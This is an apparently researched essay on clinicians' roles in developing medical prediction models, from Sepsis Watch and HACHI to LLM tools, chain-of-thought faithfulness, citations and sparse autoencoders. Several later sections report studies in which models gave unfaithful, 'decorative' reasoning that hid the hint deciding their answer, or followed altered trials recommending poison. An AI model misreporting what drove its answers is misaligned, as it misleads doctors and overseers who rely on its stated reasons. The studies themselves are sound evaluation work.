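Kiely and colleagues tested the model on 709 patients with the disease and 2.8 million without it. They divided the patients into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The results depend on how many patients a hospital is willing to call in. These figures assume that one in 10,000 patients in the comparison population has the disease:

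| Cases found, of 709 | Patients to call in | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 340 | 7% | 15% |
| 100 | 969 | 14% | 10% |
| 200 | 3,256 | 28% | 6% |
| 400 | 33,953 | 56% | 1% |

The paper concentrates on the second row. About one in ten flagged patients would have the disease, roughly a thousand times the background rate. The rate is similar among people with systemic sclerosis, a connective tissue disease, and doctors already screen them for the condition. But the model would miss 86% of cases, and finding more than half would mean testing almost 34,000 people.

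These figures come from a model without the obvious leak, and they look believable for such a rare disease. They may still overstate its performance, since all the cases came from one centre and the team had no separate group of patients for a final test. GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company, funded the work and took part in the design and analysis.

It is also unclear how much time the model would save. On average, the index date fell 76 days before the first visit to the specialist centre, though this varied widely. The test shows that the model can pick out some patients about two and a half months before they reached a specialist, but not that it could have done so a year earlier. How often and how recently patients had seen particular kinds of doctor were among the most important inputs. A run of heart and lung appointments may partly reflect doctors' growing suspicion, which is a milder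 form of the problem with late index dates.

### Trust and validation

Winter and Carusi's companion paper, *If You're Going to Trust the Machine* (2022), argues that some trust has to exist before a model is tested, although developers usually expect a successful test to create it. The paper draws on interviews with seven people about three algorithms at the same centre: the screening model, one that reads heart scans and one that looks for signs of the disease in blood samples. For example, the computer scientist tested the scan model by comparing its answers with diagnostic labels, so the result was only as reliable as those labels. The radiologist was confident in diagnoses that had come from a team meeting, but for older scans wanted to know how anyone had established that the patient had the disease, and sometimes had to reclassify them.

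According to the companion paper, people who helped choose such labels and comparisons can question the results, while a clinician who didn't may trust them blindly. The clinician on the screening project similarly distinguished trust based on some form of validation from "blind faith". This clinician compared the algorithm to a patient whose story may be unclear and whom a good doctor questions instead of taking at face value. The comparison is imperfect because a patient, unlike the algorithm, can answer follow-up questions.

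Winter and Carusi conclude that joint work makes the criteria for judging the algorithm "epistemically accessible" to everyone involved, in ways relevant to each person's expertise. The interviews support this. In the paper's closing section, they go further and describe accessibility as built into the algorithm itself. That doesn't follow, because a clinician can understand why a test of the model is fair without knowing why the model flagged a particular patient.

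The paper acknowledges that trust and validation support each other but denies that this circularity is vicious. That is fair as long as some test could still show that the trust is misplaced. Cross-validation is a limited test because it uses the labels and dates that the collaborators chose. A stronger test would flag the patients at highest risk today and check who receives the diagnosis over the next six or twelve months. The team had not done this at the time of the interviews. The data scientist pointed out that even this test could mislead, because a patient who had the disease but was not referred in that period would look like a false alarm.

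Meanwhile, the clinician had become what the data scientist called a "clinical champion". The clinician arranged for the developers to present the algorithm to about eight specialists from other centres, who criticised it and then agreed to collaborate. This helps a project get the data it needs for further tests. It also means the clinician who knows the model's faults best is one of the people recommending it.

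### Understanding, familiarity or acceptance?

According to philosophers such as Fleisher, understanding includes being able to say how an output would change if an input changed. Familiarity is weaker, since people can use a lift every day without being able to say why it has stopped between floors. Acceptance is weaker still, since a person can agree to use something for reasons unrelated to how it works.

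The pulmonary hypertension project produced some of each. The clinician's explanation of the leak showed real understanding because it identified the input responsible and implied that accuracy would fall without that input. The clinician reached this explanation without knowing the accuracy figure. But the explanation concerned the model's performance across all patients, and nothing in the interviews indicates that the clinician could explain one patient's score. Winter and Carusi acknowledge that clinicians who help with the labels come to understand the data even if they lack a "direct understanding" of how the AI works.

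Much of the remaining evidence is about familiarity. The researchers describe collaborators as recognising their own ways of working in the algorithm, so that it seems less alien. They conclude that the application became less opaque, and therefore more acceptable, at least to the extent that the clinicians endorsed moving on to validation. This measure of success is closer to acceptance. The data scientist also valued the clinician's involvement for "growing the trust". None of this shows that the clinicians became better at spotting wrong outputs. Friendly meetings every three weeks could have built trust just as well, particularly in a group that had long been quick to adopt new technology.

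To separate these possibilities, researchers could show the participating clinicians patients flagged by the corrected model and others flagged by a version with a leak they had not seen, and ask which flags they would distrust. If the clinicians did no better than similar specialists who had only read a description of the model, their involvement would have given them familiarity but little extra understanding. Neither of Winter and Carusi's papers includes such a test.

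Their best reply is that critics ask for a kind of transparency that medicine has never had. Doctors cannot see into a colleague's reasoning, and they rely on other experts to understand their scanners. These gaps cause little trouble because doctors know roughly what they don't understand and whom to ask. On this view, a model needs only enough transparency for the work at hand, and clinicians can judge it best if they know where the labels came from, what the codes mean and when staff enter them. For example, clinicians could not have learned from reading all 5,000 trees that staff enter a code just before referral.

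This is a good answer for deciding whether a model deserves further testing, as the team had to in 2019. It is less convincing for decisions about individual patients. A colleague who suspects the disease in a particular woman can usually give a reason, which another doctor can weigh. If the Sheffield model flagged her, a clinician from the project could tell her that about one in ten people it flags has the disease, but not what in her record led to the flag.

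## What happened in other projects built with clinicians?

The pulmonary hypertension team consulted clinicians while it was still choosing its data. Other teams have involved them earlier or later and let them decide different things. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a Norwegian team whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a video. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used a method called HACHI to criticise models that an AI agent drafted. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians directed an AI agent that writes code. The oldest of these projects, Sepsis Watch, went live at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina in 2018.

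| Project | Clinicians who took part | Stage | What changed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant videos | Three hospital clinicians | After training | The display only | Reactions to predictions for nine infants |
| HACHI | One doctor for each model, with data specialists | After each draft | Data, questions and selection rules | AUROC on past patients |
| Coding agent | Clinicians who wrote requests | From the first request | Training goals and model design | Accuracy on 12 tasks, six clinicians' opinions |
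| Sepsis Watch | Doctors and nurses from several departments | From choosing the problem to daily use | Labels, alerts, display and workflow | Accuracy, treatment, users' views |

### Replaying the video

Cerebral palsy is a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. Specialists watch how an infant moves, but usually cannot diagnose it confidently before the age of one or two, although treatment works better if it starts before six months. Researchers at a hospital and university in Trondheim had developed a neural network from 557 videos that takes a three-minute video of an infant and estimates the risk of cerebral palsy as a percentage.

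The developers expected clinicians to ask how the network worked. They had already tried several explanation methods, but none satisfied the clinicians. Asking what they wanted didn't help either, because the clinicians had no experience with AI. So the developers showed them predictions for real infants without explanations, always after the clinicians had decided on treatment, and waited for questions.

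For the first infant, the model's output matched the clinicians' judgment, and nobody asked any questions. For the second, the model gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one specialist asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?"

The developers then watched the clinicians disagree about an infant. One had noticed signs of cerebral palsy, and she replayed a ten-second clip, pointing at the screen, until her two colleagues agreed. To let clinicians examine the model's predictions in the same way, the developers built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window of the video. The third infant had an overall risk of 8%, and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs.

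The graph, like a heat map, shows clinicians where to look but not what the network responded to there. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians assume the model reasons as they do and rely too much on its predictions.

The eighth infant's case shows how hard this is to judge. The model put the risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" the specialist said. She replayed the video and scored the infant's movements on a standard scale, and the score was poor. The clinicians still saw no clear signs but decided to watch the child more closely. The developers considered this a success because the clinicians had taken the prediction into account while disagreeing with it. It could also have been overreliance. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, and the paper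 does not report whether this one did. Two of the paper's co-authors had also been informants in the project.

### Yes-or-no questions from an AI agent

The Norwegian clinicians could change only the display because the network was already finished. With HACHI, clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, could change the model itself several times. An AI agent, here a large language model working through fixed steps, runs the method's inner loop, and people run the outer loop.

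In the inner loop, the agent lists key phrases from each patient's notes, and a regression finds the phrases most closely associated with the outcome. The agent turns these into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, and answers them for every patient from the notes. A logistic regression then gives each question a weight. For each question in turn, the agent proposes replacements, refits the model with each one, and keeps the best if it raises the AUROC on held-out patients.

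In the outer loop, the clinical team spends an hour or two reviewing the questions, their weights and the patients the model got wrong. Data scientists then change the agent's instructions, the data or the code, and the inner loop starts again.

The first task was to use five questions to predict which children with a head injury would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury. The team consisted of a children's emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They started with records of 400 children with the diagnosis and 400 without, from two hospital campuses, Oakland and Mission Bay.

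| Round | AUROC | What the team noticed | What it changed for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about a brain bleed, another whether the note mentioned a coma score | Removed children who already had scan results; required questions about the patient |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required the direction of each weight to match the language model's medical expectation |
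| 3 | 0.90 | The AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave the two campuses equal weight in training |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay | Stopped here |

The first model had the highest AUROC, but the figure was inflated. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from a scan, and the team found that many children had arrived from another hospital already diagnosed. The referral code caused the same kind of leakage in the pulmonary hypertension project. Removing the children who arrived with a diagnosis left 304 of the 400 cases.

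The final model fits on one line:

score = 1.58 × unconsciousness + 0.73 × altered mental status + 0.25 × headache + 0.08 × head trauma − 0.22 × normal gait

Each item is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model's odds of brain injury differ by a factor of e^1.58, or about 4.9, between two children who differ only in whether they lost consciousness. The model's percentages would need adjusting before use, because the researchers deliberately included far more injured children than an emergency department would see.

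Feng and colleagues also applied PECARN, the most widely used rule for deciding which children need a head scan, to the same notes, where it had an AUROC of 0.75. With thresholds set to find about 90% of injuries, the new model correctly cleared 81% of uninjured children, against 56% for PECARN, which would mean far fewer unnecessary scans. But the new model missed 9% of injuries, while PECARN, which doctors designed to miss as few as possible, missed only 6%. The 81% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 88%.

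The second task was to predict acute kidney injury in the week after general surgery, using ten questions and records of 1,600 patients. An anaesthetist took part. The first model had an AUROC of only 0.60. The team pointed out that the default instructions covered only the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. Adding questions about surgery raised the AUROC to 0.70. The team then asked for more precise questions, such as whether the heart rate was above 100 instead of whether it was fast, and the AUROC rose to 0.73.

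The researchers also tested all three models on patients from later months, where the AUROCs were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. An older kidney score reached 0.67 on the same group. The later patients are a better test because the team had seen results on the earlier held-out patients between rounds and could have adapted to them. The later results suggest that the questions about surgery brought most of the gain. The more precise wording did not improve accuracy on these patients, but it may still help two doctors give the same answer for the same patient.

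All of these tests used old records. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors could answer the questions themselves at the bedside, without a language model. But the weights were fitted to answers the language model took from the notes, and the doctors' answers may differ.

### Control without readability

HACHI can produce only readable models. The clinicians in Zhao and colleagues' study could ask for almost anything, and most of the resulting models were deep networks. In that study, a clinician describes the task in ordinary language, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 writes a specification for the clinician to check. The agent then makes up to 30 changes to the training code, one at a time, and keeps a change only if the model improves on validation data.

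In one task, a clinician warned that a model for detecting collapsed lungs might rely on chest drains. The training images had no labels for drains, so the agent proposed training a separate drain detector, and the clinician agreed. The agent used the detector's output to balance the training images and to reduce how much information about drains the network stored. A measure of the model's dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. On drain-free images from a Japanese hospital, the AUROC rose from 0.701 to 0.898.

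This is good evidence that the warning improved the model. It is weaker evidence for having clinicians lead, because researchers have known about the drain shortcut for years and a well-read developer could have given the same instruction. Nobody checked the detector's drain labels by hand, and the researchers used those labels in both training and testing.

The clinician learned what the network had been trained to avoid, but not how it recognises a collapsed lung. The agent has standing instructions to leave out implementation details unless the clinician asks for them or needs them to understand the result. It also writes a user guide, which a clinician can question. The guide for this model recommends a threshold at which the model finds only about 60% of collapsed lungs, although it also describes a missed case as more harmful than a false alarm.

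One clinician did ask for a readable design for a network that finds wrist fractures. The agent built a network that bases its prediction on a map of the evidence for a fracture. The highest point on the map fell inside the marked area for 96.3% of fractures, but the layers that produce the map are still opaque. All six clinicians who answered a questionnaire said the agent had understood their goals, but three said the models would need extensive external testing before clinical use.

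### Sepsis Watch

Duke's clinicians had more influence than those in the other projects and chose a model they could not read. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes its development. Emergency and ward staff proposed the project in 2015, and clinicians chose the time windows and thresholds that defined a case of sepsis. An earlier warning system had exhausted staff with alerts without improving outcomes, so the new alerts went to rapid response nurses, who check the patient's record and phone the emergency doctor. The team agreed to limit high-risk alerts to four an hour, which one nurse could handle, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 flagged cases before the launch.

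They gave interpretability low priority because the cause of sepsis makes little difference to its treatment, and they preferred a higher positive predictive value. The project therefore used a recurrent neural network, a deep model for data that arrive over time.

Some users did want explanations. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. Both groups said they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid. Doctors sometimes asked the nurses why a patient had a high score, and the nurses could not tell them. One doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to lead to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. That link is plausible, since the model's inputs include tests and drugs that doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Duke later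 stopped requiring nurses to call about patients for whom the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

The model has since performed well elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on records from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and found an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96.

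The effect on patients is less clear. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped build Sepsis Watch, reports that the hospital doubled its compliance with a national standard for treating sepsis within three hours. But in Sendak and colleagues' baseline data, 51% of patients already received the three main items on time, which cannot double, so the claim must rest on a different measure. The comparison also has no control group, and other efforts to improve sepsis care could have contributed. Duke registered a trial of the programme, and trials.co's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists it as completed, but Duke does not appear to have published the results for deaths.

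*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a different deep-learning model. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot rule out other causes.

### Cost and clinicians' time

Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. The HACHI teams spent three to eight hours reviewing each model. In the coding-agent study, clinicians typically waited less than 20 minutes for a first working version.

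These figures cover different work. Duke's hours included connecting the model to the hospital's records, designing the application and training staff, while the other two studies stopped before deployment. AI agents can greatly reduce the work of producing drafts, but they do little to reduce the other work. In the four weeks before the launch, Duke's team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building working relationships between nurses and doctors who had rarely dealt with each other. Some of the work was also useful later, because Duke reused the infrastructure for other models.

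Joint development can also add to clinicians' work after the model is finished. The Norwegian clinicians had to replay parts of a video to judge a prediction, which takes longer than accepting or rejecting it outright. Sporsem and colleagues warn that this may disappoint managers who expect AI to save time.

### Who takes part

Each HACHI team had one practising doctor, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have produced different questions. In *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design*, Martens, Bakunda and colleagues (2026) write that one person cannot represent all clinicians or all patients. They cite a project in which a patient pointed out that a model's accuracy could depend on whether people took their prescribed drugs, which the researchers had not considered. They also note that research funding often cannot go directly to patient partners.

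At Duke, the nurses trusted the model more than the emergency doctors did. Three of the eight nurses interviewed had helped develop it, compared with one of the seven doctors. The nurses were also the main users and had received regular figures on the programme's success, so their greater trust may not be due to their part in its development. Sandhu and colleagues do not report separately the answers of the four who helped develop the model, and they warn that including them may have made the findings too favourable.

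Clinicians can also build their local habits into a model. Duke based its definition of sepsis partly on a government measure of treatment quality, so the model learned to predict what that measure counts as sepsis. Once a model is in use, its alerts lead clinicians to treat some patients who would never have developed sepsis, and those patients' records can distort the next round of training. In Norway, the developers copied the way clinicians settled disagreements. A clinician who replays a clip until her colleagues agree may be showing them something they missed or wearing down their doubts, and the model's graph can direct attention in a similar way.

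Joint review can also expose local habits. The HACHI team compared two campuses and found that loss of consciousness was a strong predictor at Oakland, a trauma centre that receives more severe cases, but not at Mission Bay. A data scientist could have made this comparison alone, but the doctors' knowledge of the two hospitals helped to explain the difference.

### Patterns that clinicians would not have proposed

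HACHI is less likely to miss unrecognised signs of disease than a model limited to clinicians' ideas, because the agent proposes most of the questions. Its final models included normal gait for brain injury and sleep apnoea for kidney injury, neither of which is common in existing scores. But it can only find patterns that appear in the notes and fit a yes-or-no question.

The rule about the direction of weights further restricts the model. It would have usefully blocked the finding that asthma protects pneumonia patients, but it would also block a true discovery that contradicts current medical opinion. The language model supplies that opinion, so clinicians would need to see the rejected questions to know what the rule has excluded. In the brain injury task, the AUROC stayed at 0.90 when the team introduced the rule, so any loss of accuracy was probably small. Feng and colleagues did not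 train an unrestricted model on the same notes, which would have shown how much accuracy the whole approach loses.

### Was there a control group?

None of these studies had a control group, meaning a similar team that built a model for the same task without clinicians. Zhao and colleagues say that such a group would be hard to form because about 90% of programmers now use coding agents every week. That is a weak reason, because a study could compare clinicians working alone with an agent to developers who consult clinicians and use the same agent.

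HACHI comes closest to testing whether clinicians' feedback improves a model. Feng and colleagues simulated an expert who is consulted only once by taking a list of risk factors from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. For brain injury, they also used the research behind PECARN. Models built on these lists had an AUROC of 0.88 for brain injury, compared with 0.91 for HACHI, and 0.70 for kidney injury, compared with 0.73. The gap was wider on the later kidney patients, at 0.67 compared with 0.76. However, HACHI also had an agent searching for better questions, so the difference is not due to the feedback alone. Running the agent for longer did not significantly improve the results, which makes it more likely that the feedback helped. A fairer control would have given the agent the same number of rounds with comments from data scientists only.

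Duke considered randomising patients but decided against it, partly because the same small group of trained nurses would have influenced the care of both groups. Even a randomised trial would have compared Sepsis Watch with ordinary care, not with a model built without clinicians. Epic's second sepsis model cannot serve as that comparison. Its AUROCs in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* were mostly lower than Sepsis Watch's at Summa Health, but the developers used different definitions of sepsis and the tests took place in different hospitals.

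## What changes when the tool is built on a general-purpose language model?

Duke's clinicians defined what counted as a case of sepsis for their model, but a hospital that buys a tool built on a large language model can't make that kind of choice. A company has already trained the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusted it to answer questions, usually without disclosing what the text was. Clinicians also have no medical label or index date to check, because the same model answers questions about drug doses and writes computer code. HACHI avoided the problem by using a language model only to build a short formula, but popular tools show doctors the language model's own answers.

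Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, describes how about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence. The service's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of some 270 million queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 13.9% diagnosis. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), between 35% and 88% of clinicians' questions were about fields other than their own, depending on the specialty. Doctors are least likely to notice a wrong answer to such questions. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure whether the answers were right.

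### What clinicians can still decide

Clinicians can influence the steps that come after the company's training:

| Step | What clinicians can decide | What a user can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text that precedes every question, such as an order to answer only from guidelines | What the developer told the model to do |
| Retrieved sources | Which documents the software searches | What the model had to work from |
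| Fine-tuning examples | Which sample answers the developer uses for further training | What kind of answer the model learned to imitate |
| Tests | Which questions to ask and what counts as a good answer | How often the answers are good on similar questions |

Retrieval probably gives clinicians the most influence. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that cuts documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that it can find the passages closest to a question and pass them to the model. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models follow such passages. It took 203 questions about treatments and the clinical trials needed to answer them, and replaced the treatment's name with a made-up word, an unsuitable drug, an everyday object or a poison. Nine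 models mostly gave the answer that the altered trials supported, even when the "treatment" was mustard gas. Telling the models to be sceptical made little difference, as they still answered "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often for the altered trials than for the real ones.

A bad document can therefore produce a dangerous answer. But the same result means that clinicians who choose the documents have real control over the answers their colleagues get, and that users who can see the list of documents know something useful about the tool.

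Fine-tuning reveals less about the model. *CheXthought* (2026) collects clinicians' written reasoning about chest X-rays and records of where they looked. The clinicians who wrote the examples know what the model learned to imitate, but a model might learn to write like a radiologist without learning to read an X-ray. To check for this, the researchers also tested models with the image missing or the relevant area blacked out. In Mo and colleagues' study, a model with extra medical training was no more likely than the others to treat the false trials as suspect.

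*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of what this adjustment achieves. 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models to 620 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system wrote each answer. OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 on source quality.

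The second figure is odd because the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations, though results were similar for a smaller group who did see them. The physicians' agreement on which answers were easier to verify was also barely above chance (0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. Test results apply only to the version the physicians saw, so a hospital has to repeat the test whenever the company replaces the underlying model.

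### Do the written reasons explain the answer?

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning reads like a colleague's explanation and needs no extra software. Each piece of text the model produces depends on everything before it, so the written reasons can affect the answer. But the question alone may determine the answer, in which case the reasons are a post-hoc explanation that may or may not reflect how the model reached it.

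*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and medically correct without having caused its answer. Grading the reasoning therefore cannot show whether it produced the answer. To test that, researchers have to change something, such as a detail in the patient's record, and see how the model's response changes. Suppose a model advises a doctor to stop a hip-surgery patient's ibuprofen and gives his raised creatinine as the reason. The doctor changes the creatinine to a normal value and asks again in a new conversation. If the reasons still mention a raised creatinine, they do not match the record. If the advice changes but the reasons leave out creatinine, they omit what changed the advice. If both change sensibly, that supports the explanation but does not prove it.

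Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this on a large scale with exam questions. They reversed the severity of a condition, negated a symptom or changed the patient's age or sex, and checked both the reasoning and the answer. Averaged over 11 models, the results were:

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 2.9% | 7.6% |
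| Reasoning did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

In one case, the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form. The model still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug.

The 72.9% figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so most of the changes did not require a new answer. A model could also take a detail into account without mentioning it. The models were small, and the researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial models they tested. Two further checks nevertheless suggest that the written reasoning does not drive the answer, which is what Xu and colleagues mean by calling it "decorative". Deleting or corrupting steps in the reasoning barely affected the accuracy of most of the models,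 and the nine models tested without written reasoning typically did about as well. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning misleads, and say that it may still help a reader check the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a model's stated reasons mention a change to the prompt that decides its answer. The study gave 100 exam questions to three leading commercial models of 2025, adding a hint that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, so the hint clearly determined many of these answers. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

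Such a blunt hint would be unusual in a medical record, and developers train these models to follow what users tell them. But a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could have a similar effect, and a doctor reading the model's stated reasons would not know that the letter had determined its answer. Something similar may happen with images. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave chest X-ray models false cues, such as a fake radiologist's opinion. Cues in the text altered the explanations more than cues in the image did.

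Other tests remove a model's stated reasons from the question one at a time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models name the key clinical facts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. Removing a fact changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. In a similar test by Afolabi and colleagues, the figure was about 10%.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A model might diagnose kidney injury whenever at least two of three signs are present. If a patient has all three, removing any one leaves two, so the answer never changes and the model scores zero, even though it listed exactly the facts it used. Bolla and colleagues found that the stated facts mattered less often for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), which they call a paradox and attribute to shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that easy questions contain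 several clues that point to the same answer, which would fit with the scores being lowest on easy questions.

Bolla and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanation as a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. For a doctor, it may be more useful to read the explanation as an argument. If the reason given is that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of a patient with a raised creatinine, she can judge that from her own knowledge, whether or not it affected the model's advice. However, she cannot use the explanation to find out what else affected the advice.

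### Does the source support the sentence?

A citation has a similar advantage, because a guideline that supports a sentence does so regardless of how the model came to write it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation.

Even when an AI tool cites a real paper, the paper often doesn't fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of existing papers that AI research agents had produced. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A language model made these judgments from titles and abstracts alone, so the full text may have supported some of the claims. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

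Quotations are easier to check than whole papers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, told 14 models to answer 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program checked that the words really appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether they supported every part of the sentence. Its verdicts closely matched those of two people, both authors of the paper. Results for four of the models show where the problem lies:

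| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotations fully supported | Claims supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised a daily dose of aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The accompanying quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the week. A hurried doctor who saw that the dose matched might assume the week did too.

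The last column shows that the models had usually read the missing evidence but failed to quote it. This fault is easier to fix than inventing a claim. Zhang and colleagues found that stricter instructions improved most models, though a gap remained. The questions also favoured the models, because the guidelines always contained the answer.

*Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) reports a much better result for a system that draws on selected sources about hormone disorders. A clinical reviewer checked its citations for 60 exam questions and found that every cited passage supported the chosen answer, which is an easier standard than supporting every detail of every sentence. Still, the result suggests that clinicians can improve citations by choosing the sources.

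The doctor has to judge whether a cited source fits the patient. A guideline may be out of date, or may not apply to a man with one kidney. According to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), an editorial published with the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence said that a reference does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted it correctly or applied it properly to the patient. Some of the American and Dutch primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* checked the sources, and the study reports that this gave them a sense of security. That feeling is justified if they compare the source with the tool's sentence, but much less so if they only recognise the name of a respected journal.

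### Naming what happens inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. When a network processes an image or a piece of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, so nobody can give it a meaningful name. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites h as a much longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

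z = max(0, Wh + b), ĥ = Vz + c

Each entry in z is called a feature. Ideally, it responds to one recognisable thing, such as a pacemaker. Training chooses the weights W and V and the constants b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the rebuilt list ĥ is close to h. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features and so pushes most of them to zero. Suppose one description of an X-ray uses ten features with a total activity of 5 and leaves an error of 0.2, while another uses two features with a total activity of 2 and leaves an error of 0.5. If λ is 0.05, the two terms add up to 0.45 for the detailed description and 0.60 for the short one, so training favors the detailed one. If λ is 0.2, the sums are 1.2 and 0.9, so training favors the short one. To name a feature, a person or another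 AI model examines the images that activate it most and identifies what they have in common.

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to MedCLIP, the chest X-ray model in which Pedersen and colleagues had found signs of reliance on chest drains. By the paper's measures, the features were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's raw numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that just ten features could preserve up to 87.8% of an imaging model's performance on later tasks.

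A radiologist could read ten features much as she would read the findings in a concept bottleneck model. People choose those findings in advance, whereas an autoencoder's features get their names afterwards, and in both of these studies an AI model named them. It might label a feature "collapsed lung" when the feature really responds to the drain that treats one. A radiologist who looked through the images might catch this, and checking names would be a sensible job for clinicians. The 87.8% is also a best case, and if the hospital keeps running the original model, the ten features leave out part of what that model uses.

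So far, the method is mainly useful to researchers. *Attention Without Grounding* cites a study in which researchers traced a medical model's inconsistent answers to reworded questions to a single feature, then reduced the inconsistency by retraining a small part of the model. Such a repair requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give for their leading commercial models. Even with access, a doctor on a ward would need someone else to train the autoencoder and check the names given to its features before she could use them to learn anything about her patient.

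### Asking the model questions

Unlike the pulmonary hypertension algorithm, a language model can answer a doctor's follow-up questions. Some of the primary care doctors in the American and Dutch study already test a model's output by challenging it with more questions. Being able to ask could be a gain in access by Nyrup and Robinson's standard, which depends on the audience. A conversation can start from what a particular doctor does not understand, whereas a chart of SHAP values is the same for everyone. But clinicians may use such a tool differently. In an experiment by Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, senior clinicians tended to challenge an interactive tool and junior ones tended to rely on it.

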